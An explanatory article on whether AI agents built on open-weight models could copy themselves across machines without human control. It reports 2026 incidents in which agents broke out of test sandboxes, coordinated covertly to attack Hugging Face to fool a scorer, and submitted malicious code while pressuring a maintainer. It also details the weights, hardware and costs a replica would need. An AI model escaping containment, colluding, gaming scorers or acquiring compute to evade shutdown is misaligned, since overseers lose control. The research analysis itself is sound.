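# Open-weight models and autonomous AI replication

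## What are open-weight models, and what is autonomous replication?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. An AI system replicates autonomously when it makes working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Researchers have tested AI systems for that ability since 2023, at first with models that ran only on their developers' servers. Open-weight models have since become good enough at programming and operating computers that a system built on one might copy itself from machine to machine, buy or seize the computing power it runs on, and keep running with nobody in charge of it.

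### Weights, inference and the harness

Today's AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network processes a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

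Engineers also call weights parameters, and they measure a model's size by how many it has. The small open-weight models studied in recent replication research may have only a few billion. Some of the most capable closed models may have more than five trillion, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

This expensive training produces a file containing the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, at about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with the file can run the model to get output, which is called inference. Answering a request takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, but the machine needs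 enough memory to hold the weights.

A model by itself only turns an input, usually text, into an output. To act on the world it needs a harness, the software around the model that lets it issue commands, use tools and keep notes (many researchers call this "scaffolding"). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out the action it chooses, and the harness executes that action on a computer, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next step. A model and harness running in this loop make up an AI agent. Harnesses are ordinary programs, far smaller than the weights, and developers have published several that anyone may use.

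Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. It costs much less than the original training. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also undo that teaching, even by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards.

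### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Because every request goes through these servers, the developer can watch for abuse, change the safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this control with the position of a developer whose weights are public.

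Governments can use this control too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order is possible because Anthropic controls access to those models. Nobody could carry out the same order for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private disks.

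Publishing the weights permanently gives up this control. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the open release of weights irreversible, and companies that release weights agree. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again.

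According to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, withdrawing a model after its weights are released fails in practice. A developer can take the files off Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to remove. Users can also run open-weight models on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do. However, the NTIA notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators therefore have some power over them even when the developer has none.

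Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". Strictly, that term also covers the training data and training code, which most developers who publish weights withhold. The difference matters little for replication, because a copy needs the weights and the software that runs them, but not the data or code used in training.

### What a replicator needs

Kinniment and colleagues coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which much of the later literature uses, and tied it to four abilities. The system can make money, by honest work or by crime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its own weights and harness on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a plan is failing and try another. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, instead divides replication into obtaining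 the weights, getting them running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and holding on to the machines over time.

The two lists largely overlap. A replicator needs a copy of the weights, along with the harness and the instructions that set the agent's goal, all of which Air and colleagues count as parts of a copy. Duplicating the weights file is easy and exact. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, an artificial-life study, Hintze (2026) argues that a lineage of perfect copies has no inherited variation and so cannot evolve by natural selection. "Adaptation" as Kinniment and colleagues use the term does not require evolution, because an agent with unchanging weights can still find another way around an obstacle, much as a person can without any change in their genes.

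The copy also needs a machine with enough memory and processing power to run it. Once installed, it becomes a replica, a copy that answers requests independently of the machine it came from. It must then keep access to its new machine, since a rented server stops when the payments stop, and the owner of a hijacked one may notice and wipe it. An AI system is self-sustaining if it can keep obtaining the computing power it runs on, whether by buying or seizing it.

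Finally, the replica must be able to do all this again. A copy that sits idle on another machine is only a backup. In one AI Security Institute test, an agent had to deploy a copy across a network, and the copy then had to perform the same task.

A language model depends on chips, electricity and software that people make, so one might object that it doesn't truly replicate itself. Hintze replies that no organism meets that standard either, since even a virus relies entirely on its host's machinery to spread. The comparison is fair, but the dependence still matters in practice, because whoever owns the chips and supplies the electricity keeps some control over the model.

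The lists differ on how the system first gets its weights. The AI Security Institute tests whether an agent can extract weights from a guarded environment. When a model copies its own weights out of its developer's computers, researchers call it self-exfiltration. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left self-exfiltration out of their definition because they wanted a threshold that would still apply if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights.

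### Worms, rogue systems and the difference between can and does

Programs that copy themselves are older than modern AI. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, define a worm as software that spreads between computers by copying itself, with nobody directing each step. An AI worm would carry a model with it, or download one on arrival, so it could work out how to handle machines its author had never seen. Somebody writes and releases a worm for a purpose, though they may later lose control of how it spreads.

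Rogue replication is autonomous replication by AI systems that no person controls. In 2024, the evaluation group METR described it as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a system might begin copying itself unprompted, or it might start as someone's worm and later escape their control. Rogue replication is broader than "loss of control" as Bengio and colleagues define it, which covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that narrow definition to reserve emergency planning for catastrophes. A few stray replicas that a hosting company deletes the same day would be rogue but would fall well short of that definition.

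An AI system replicates of its own accord only if it has both the capability, meaning that it can succeed when it tries, and the propensity, meaning that it tries unprompted. Experimenters measure capability by telling an agent to replicate and seeing how far it gets. To measure propensity, they give the agent some other task, or none, and watch what it does. One can change without the other. Air and colleagues cite figures from the AI Security Institute in which measured success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while the institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

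That is reassuring about the models the institute tested, as their developers supplied them. It is less reassuring about open-weight models, because a person can add the missing propensity by fine-tuning the model to pursue replication, or simply by instructing it to, and no developer is in a position to notice.

### From the first tests to the question of open weights

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR made the first broad attempt to measure replication ability. They built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the leading models of that year, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included a phishing attack on a student who had consented to take part, and the researchers intercepted every email. They gave the agents working accounts and credentials in all but a few tasks, because they wanted to test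 steps separately and the agents so often failed to create accounts themselves.

The study measured capability only. When a model refused a task, the human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue. In the phishing run that the study describes in detail, the overseer did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions.

The agents completed 9 of 48 runs, all nine on the four simplest tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing news articles and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. No agent finished any of the other eight tasks. One of these now looks especially relevant because it asked the agent to install GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on a rented server. The agent that got furthest rented a large machine and downloaded some suitable code. Another did not save the key it needed to log in. Across the tasks,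 the agents repeated failing commands, invented results, and in some cases shut down the process they were running on.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication. They also warned that this might change with the next generation of models, better harnesses or deliberate fine-tuning, and it has. By 2025 the best of seven models in *RepliBench* scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of component tasks, counting a task as passed if one of ten attempts succeeded, though no model could yet do every part. In 2026 Air and colleagues showed open-weight models carrying out the full cycle, replicas included, against servers that the researchers had made easy to break into. The failures of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

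The early definition has held up better than the early results. Kinniment and colleagues treated readily available weights as a possible result of a leak or theft, but developers of open-weight models deliberately make the weights available from the start.

Whether this makes rogue replication more likely is disputed. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases it more than releasing a closed model does. They say they will add it if evidence appears. Z.AI has an interest in the answer because it publishes open-weight models, but the framework applies a common standard, which the NTIA calls marginal risk. This is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, other technologies and weights already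 in circulation make possible.

The dispute is about three questions. Would a rogue system still have to steal its developer's guarded weights, or could it run on a published model? Could it afford the hardware it needs, or take over machines and keep control of them? And are open models good enough to keep the whole process going without help, through all the small failures that stopped the agents of 2023?

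## Does a rogue AI still need to steal its own weights?

A rogue system built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, because they are already public. A closed model could install an open model elsewhere to carry on its work instead of stealing its own weights. It needs to steal them only if its aims depend on running those weights where its developer cannot reach them.

### Four routes to another machine

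Getting the weights is easiest for an open model. It can copy its files from the machine it runs on, or the new machine can download them from a public site such as Hugging Face. Downloading matters most for agents that use an open model through a hosting company's API, because they cannot read the files on the company's servers. Either way, the agent still needs a machine with enough memory to run the model.

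To exfiltrate itself, a closed model must gain read access to weights its developer guards, move them out before anyone stops the transfer, and find hardware big enough to run them. Nolan reports that some closed models may exceed five trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that many parameters would fill about 10 terabytes, more than 80 times the size of Qwen3.5-122B. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, cites file size and the safeguards some companies have begun to add as reasons current models would find self-exfiltration hard.

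A closed model can avoid stealing its own weights by installing an open model to act for it. Kinniment and colleagues tested an early version of this in 2023 with their GPT-J task. Air and colleagues later had closed models install Qwen, and some of the agents they tested chose to download public weights. The closed model needs a machine it can use and a way to instruct the open model, but it doesn't need any of its developer's secrets.

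An agent can also move to a new machine without copying a model. If a few text files hold its instructions, character and memory, it can copy those files, start a harness on the new machine and send requests to any model it can access. The machine can be small and cheap because the model runs elsewhere, but the agent then depends on whoever runs that model.

### Agents that consist of a few text files

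*Personality Self-Replicators* is about this last possibility. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that attracted intense interest from late January 2026 and became the most popular software project on GitHub. Users give an OpenClaw agent a name and a personality, which are stored in text files, and a language model generates its words and actions.

The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the software. By one essay's calculation, a slow home connection could upload the agent's files in about a second, even allowing a megabyte for its history and to-do lists. At the same speed, uploading the weights of Qwen3.5-122B would take about 26 hours, and those of a 10-terabyte closed model about three months.

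In the essay's harmless example, a user asks an agent to copy itself to a cloud server. The agent does so through the user's account, leaving two agents running with the same personality. The author worries about what happens when nobody is in charge of the copy, perhaps because the user has stopped watching it or because the agent has found hosting that no single person controls. A project called Moltbunker advertised such hosting to AI agents. The author thinks it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but expects that somebody could build a working version within a year.

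These agents could also evolve, unlike the lineages of perfect copies that Hintze describes. An agent can edit its own files, and its copies inherit the edits. Agents whose edits help them spread will leave more copies, and an agent might also redesign itself on purpose. One commenter on the essay expected such replicators to produce many offspring and spend little on each. A parent that can afford 500 million tokens of model use (tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies charge) could give 100 copies 5 million each, so that losing any one copy would matter little. The commenter warned that defenders who removed most of the agents and then stopped would leave behind the ones hardest to remove, as happens with bacteria when patients stop taking antibiotics too early.

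The author compares all of this to computer viruses, which waste people's money and time and damage trust, and does not present it as a threat to human survival. The likely harms are scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. In the comments, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start. The commenter who predicted cheap offspring gave even odds that such replicators would appear by the end of the year.

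The estimate was low mainly because the agents depended on other people's models. In March 2026 the author judged open models too poor at long tasks to keep such an agent running, so it would have to use a model from one of a handful of companies, which could refuse to serve it. Another commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found it annoyingly passive because it kept asking permission even for things the user wanted done. This commenter blamed the training of the closed model behind it, and expected the danger to arrive when open models, with their safeguards removed, could do what the best closed models did in March, which the commenter guessed would take six to nine months. That was probably too long, since Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open model only about three months behind the best closed ones.

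One commenter found the threat unconvincing, pointing out that agents still failed the checks websites use to keep out bots and had trouble opening accounts. The commenter thought replication without a human instruction was too unlikely to plan for, and that early failures would give defenders time to learn. The author replied that whether anyone controls an agent now matters more than how it started, because a person may start one deliberately or through a careless instruction.

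That answer is persuasive about responsibility for an agent, but it doesn't address the practical objection. The essay describes a mechanism and estimates how hard each part would be, without showing an agent that kept itself going for weeks. The author proposed tests for that. The author also later credited *RepliBench* with considering agents that replicate through an API a year earlier.

### The escapes of summer 2026

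Closed models got out of their test environments in 2026, and newspapers reported it as AI escaping. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An AI system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment meant to hold it. In October 2026, Sourbut counted both as having happened and the other two as still hypothetical. Theft of weights matters mainly for full escape, because a system that has left its developer's computers needs a model to run on, whereas an infiltrator works inside an organisation that already runs it.

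The biggest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the prototype drove most of the incident and was never intended for release. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

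OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It had also accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found they could leave each other messages through a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On 11 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and began to move through its systems.

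The models choosing those commands were still running in experiments that OpenAI had started. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The investigators think the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the scorer also contributed to the drop. The agents had broken into another company but lasted only as long as their runs at OpenAI, which fits Sourbut's judgement that no full escape had occurred.

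OpenAI could therefore stop its models by shutting down its own experiments. In a separate case that month, it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox (a closed-off environment for testing software) and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a company has to notice the problem first. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

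Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models also hacked companies during internal testing. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, attributes that case to a misconfigured evaluation but classes OpenAI's as agents exploiting weaknesses in their containment. According to Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, neither Anthropic nor Meta, which had its own incident, detected the problem at the time. A later review of 141,000 evaluation runs and a notice from a testing partner revealed the cases. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore stop a model, but may not learn for a long time that it needs to.

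A third incident took place in July, when the AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge with access to the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol for a little of it, according to Scientific American. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The institute said no harm resulted.

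None of the runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved completed the challenge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) attributes this to human vigilance, the websites' defences, and agents running out of tokens. An agent can run out of tokens only if someone else supplies its computing power. An agent running an open model on a machine it had seized would have no token allowance, though it could still lose the machine.

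Some experts object to calling any of this an escape. Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* quotes one who argues that people built tests that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual security, and underestimated the models. On this view, poor containment is not evidence that an AI system chose to get away. That fits the Hugging Face case, where the agents were trying to get a passing score. Stealing weights would have done little to help them, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a closed model would try to steal its weights if it had a reason to.

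It is better evidence about how a task can pass from one agent to another through text. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that the agents' messages changed what their recipients did. He argued that if the same thing happened through email or shared documents between people's personal agents, it would have the ingredients of a worm. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The models had not moved, but their notes were now on a server that OpenAI did not own, where any other agent could read them.

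### What a different model would preserve

If one of these agents had installed an open model on a machine outside OpenAI and passed on its task, the end of the agent's run would not have stopped that model. This is the argument that open weights make theft unnecessary. An agent can download the files without breaking into anything, and replication counts as rogue if no person controls it. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents now relying on closed models will move to open ones so that no provider can cut them off.

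A substitute is likely to be weaker than the closed model that installed it, and may fail at tasks that model could do. The same author considers stealing weights a much graver threat than copying text files, since a model able to steal its own weights would be advanced enough for a takeover to be a real risk. Public weights reduce the ability a rogue system needs to get started, but they don't give it the abilities of the strongest closed models, so developers still have good reason to guard those models' weights.

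The other drawback is that the substitute may have different goals. How much this matters depends on what has to survive for an agent to count as the same one. A commenter on the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several candidates: the weights, a character produced by prompting and fine-tuning, a single conversation with its accumulated context, and the whole system of model, tools and memory. Each could replicate in its own way and with different accuracy. The essay itself focuses only on the identity files, since an agent can download its harness again and use another model.

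The Hugging Face incident shows that having the same weights does not make two agents the same. Many agents ran on the same few models, yet they took different names, worked on different tasks and sometimes came into conflict. Each agent's instructions and record of past actions distinguish it from the others. A closed model that stole its weights but left its notes behind would start again with no memory of its escape or the reasons for it.

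Agents with different weights also worked together in the attack, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The most important organiser was an agent that joined about ten hours after the message board began. Its predecessor, which had the same task, gave it a file of research on how to cheat. The organiser then directed hundreds of other agents, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. An agent could therefore serve a shared aim without surviving itself, since others would carry it on.

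This gives some support to the idea that a successor could take over an agent's aims, but these agents had an advantage that an open model would lack. They all came from one company and faced the same benchmark, so they shared an objective before they communicated. An open model from a different developer would have only the instructions it received, and fine-tuning could have trained it to refuse them. Another commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Claude has a fairly limited range of characters whatever the prompt, which suggests that much of an agent's character is in its weights and doesn't move with its text files.

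A successor could best serve aims that its predecessor can state clearly and whose results are easy to check. If an agent's aim is to keep a server paid for or to make more copies, a different model that understands the instruction and is willing to follow it may do just as well. Many rogue systems could have aims like these, particularly those that begin with an instruction from a person. An aim that training has built into a model's behaviour and nobody has written down is harder to pass on. The model would have to describe a tendency it may not fully recognise in itself, and the successor would interpret the description in its own way. Developers have much the same difficulty when they try to give a model the goals they intend.

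A closed model could make up for some of this by supervising its substitute and correcting its mistakes, but only while its developer kept it running. After a shutdown, the substitute would have only the last instructions the original gave it. If the original's aim is its own survival, even a capable and obedient substitute would not be enough, and the original would have to steal its own weights and take its memory files too.

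## What hardware does an open model need, and what does it cost to rent?

An open model needs enough fast memory to hold its weights and the text it is processing. A small but capable model fits on a single gaming graphics card, or on a rented chip that costs $1 to $4 an hour. The leading open models of late 2026 need one or more large servers, for a total rent of roughly $20,000 to $100,000 a month.

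### The memory calculation

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A GPU has its own memory, which is much faster than a computer's main memory. It reads the model's weights again for every step of output, so weights kept anywhere else slow it down badly. A simple rule gives the amount of GPU memory a model needs:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

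Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. The open model Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 54 GB at 16 bits and about 14 GB at 4 bits. Air and colleagues tested this model on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, which would leave about 26 GB free with 16-bit weights.

Most of the working memory holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so far, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 260 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 tokens would fill the remaining 26 GB. Agents use a lot of this memory because their record of commands and results keeps growing. In Air and colleagues' experiments, when an agent broke into a server but didn't finish copying itself, it was usually because the text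 had outgrown the model's limit or a file transfer had timed out.

Newer designs need much less working memory. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 93 layers. Only 24 of them keep a record that grows with the text, and those 24 compress it. On these figures, a million-token session would need just under 30 GB.

### Quantisation and mixture-of-experts

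Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision. It is like rounding every price on a long bill, where each number is slightly wrong but the total usually stays close. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the file size and usually reduces quality only slightly. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the errors are larger. Kimi K3's format limits these errors by giving each group of 32 weights its own scaling factor, which raises the average storage to about 4.25 bits per weight.

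According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company also applied quantisation during the later stages of training, so that training could correct for the rounding errors. Someone who quantises a finished model can round each weight to the nearest available value, or can run sample text through the model to find a rounding that does less damage. PhalaCloud's *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8* describes a 4-bit version of Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3, for which PhalaCloud used records of coding agents at work as the sample text. The 4-bit version runs at the same speed as the 8-bit one and leaves about twice as much room for working memory. Rounding errors probably matter more to an agent than to a person asking one question, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and a single bad command can ruin the run.

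Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation but not memory. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, about 4%, for any one token. It therefore does roughly as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to store all of them. It can keep the idle ones in ordinary memory, but this causes a long wait whenever the router picks one.

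A mixture-of-experts model is usually weaker than an ordinary model of the same total size. Air and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It copied itself less often than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all its parameters for every token, though each model had only a few dozen runs. A replicator short of memory may do better with an ordinary model, even though it is slower.

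### What the leading open models need

The best open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more late-stage training. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. The K3 download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. It is larger than the 4-bit figure partly because it includes scaling factors and partly because Moonshot left some parts of the network, including the attention layers, at higher precision. Converting the file to another 4-bit format would barely reduce its size.

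A standard server with eight NVIDIA H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, well under half of what K3 needs. Three such servers would hold it. Newer chips have more memory, and Moonshot's model card lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300s as compatible. Hugging Face user ghostplant reported in *This might be the cheapest GPU type for Kimi K3* that a single server with eight AMD MI300s could run the model, while eight NVIDIA B200s had trouble starting it.

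Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Northflank, a cloud company, interprets this as advice for serving many customers quickly, because the chips must constantly exchange data when the model's experts are spread across them. A rogue system with few users could run on far fewer chips if slower output were acceptable.

It could also choose a smaller model. SemiAnalysis puts GLM-5.3 at about 753 billion parameters, and JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8* gives file sizes of about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits and 756 GB at 8 bits. At 4 bits it would take up around 400 GB, which fits on one server of eight H100s with memory left over. SemiAnalysis reports that in August 2026, GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. K3.1 Pro has since improved on K3, but the tie shows that a model can be about as capable as one four times its size.

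### Three tiers of hardware and their prices

Open models fall into three tiers by the hardware they need:

- **One consumer graphics card.** NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for a model of 27 billion parameters at 4 bits and a fairly long session.
- **One data-centre GPU.** An A100 or H100 with 80 GB can run the same model at 16 bits, or a larger one after quantisation.
- **A server with several GPUs.** Two H100s can run Qwen3.5-122B at about 8 bits. Eight can run GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more H100s than that, or newer chips.

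In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the cost of renting one A100 at $1–2 an hour and two H100s at $5–8. Those figures are still about right. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026, updated that November) reports that most single H100s rent for $2–7 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39, or about $6.78 for two.

The same chip can cost several times more from one company than from another. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Google charged $88.49 an hour for a server with eight H100s. Amazon charged $47.76 for reserved time on a similar one, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The cheapest offers are often interruptible, so the owner can take the machine back at short notice. An agent that rented them would have to move often or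 keep a spare copy running elsewhere.

The table shows the monthly cost of running a model continuously at these prices, assuming 730 hours a month. The A100 row uses Air and colleagues' range. The rows for one and two H100s use Narahari's median, and the rows for larger systems use a range from that median to Amazon's price. The consumer card's figures are the cost of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the card drawing its full 575 watts.

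| Hardware | Example of a model that fits | Per hour | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090, owned | 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | $0.09 | $63 | $760 |
| One A100 | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | $1–2 | $730–1,460 | $8,800–17,500 |
| One H100 | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | $3.39 | $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Two H100s | Qwen3.5-122B at 8 bits | $6.78 | $4,900 | $59,000 |
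| Eight H100s | GLM-5.3 at 4 bits | $27–48 | $20,000–35,000 | $238,000–418,000 |
| 24 H100s | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | $81–143 | $59,000–105,000 | $713,000–1,255,000 |

Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it over a long period. An H100 cost $25,000–35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Renting one for a year at the median price costs about the same. But the buyer also needs a server, a building to house it and someone to install it. An agent with no human helper can rent far more easily than it can buy, provided it can pay and get past any identity checks.

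Rents can rise as chips age. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen by 40%, partly because open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 had become popular. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. An agent might therefore pay more for an hour on the same chip and still get more done, because it can run a better model.

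### How soon frontier performance reaches a gaming card

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it takes 6 to 12 months for a model that runs on one consumer graphics card to match the best models in the world. The card it used for the estimate was an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The estimate compares scores on four measures: two sets of exam questions, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' votes. On the combined index, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and a Qwen model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later.

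Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. If the lag has stayed the same, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run models about as good as the best closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. Air and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in copying itself as often as GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, succeeded in installing a Qwen model. The best closed model they tested did much better than either.

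The lag is likely to be longer in practice, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the scores may overstate what the models can do. Second, consumer cards have limited memory. Air and colleagues cite Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for a consumer card, but a model that size needs 80 GB at 16 bits and fits on an RTX 5090 only after heavy quantisation. They ran their small models on A100s, so their success rates may not hold for compressed versions on a consumer card. An agent that works for hours also needs more working memory than a model answering an exam question, and a 32 GB card has little to spare.

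### How many suitable machines there are

NVIDIA reports its revenue but not how many of each chip it sells, so any total for suitable GPUs is a rough guess. But the supply is certainly large compared with what a few replicas would need. Amazon alone offers clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or similar chips, according to IntuitionLabs. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people run a model themselves. Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face recorded 442,064 downloads, but few households own a machine that could run the full model, and one user or automated system may download it many times.

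A replicator could get far fewer machines than exist. If it rents, it competes with other customers in a tight market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. If it breaks in, it needs a poorly defended machine with an internet connection and a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers exposed to the internet have such a GPU, and they think finding them would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Home computers with good gaming cards are also possible targets, but their owners switch them off and notice when games run slowly. Weaker devices such as TV boxes are far more common, but a useful model would have to be very small or spread across many of them.

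### How much work one copy does in an hour

The speed of a single session depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights, which it must do for each token. An A100 reads about two terabytes a second, so with 54 GB of weights it can produce at most about 37 tokens a second, or 133,000 an hour. At 4 bits the same model has a quarter as much data to read, and an RTX 5090, whose memory is nearly as fast, could in principle produce more than 100 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, and much of what an agent writes is reasoning or commands that fail.

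Tokens are only a rough measure of useful work. In Air and colleagues' experiments, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which costs at most about $2 on a single rented A100. Harder jobs cost far more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each. That amount would rent Amazon's eight-GPU server for about 21 hours.

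One copy of the weights can also serve many agents at once. For each step, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for every agent, so total output rises with each added agent until the GPU runs out of computing power or working memory. This is why cloud companies can sell access to large models so cheaply. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of Kimi K3's output. An agent writing 50 tokens a second continuously would pay $2.70 an hour, plus a smaller charge for the text it reads. If the agent instead rented 24 H100s to run its own copy of the model, it would pay at least $81 an hour.

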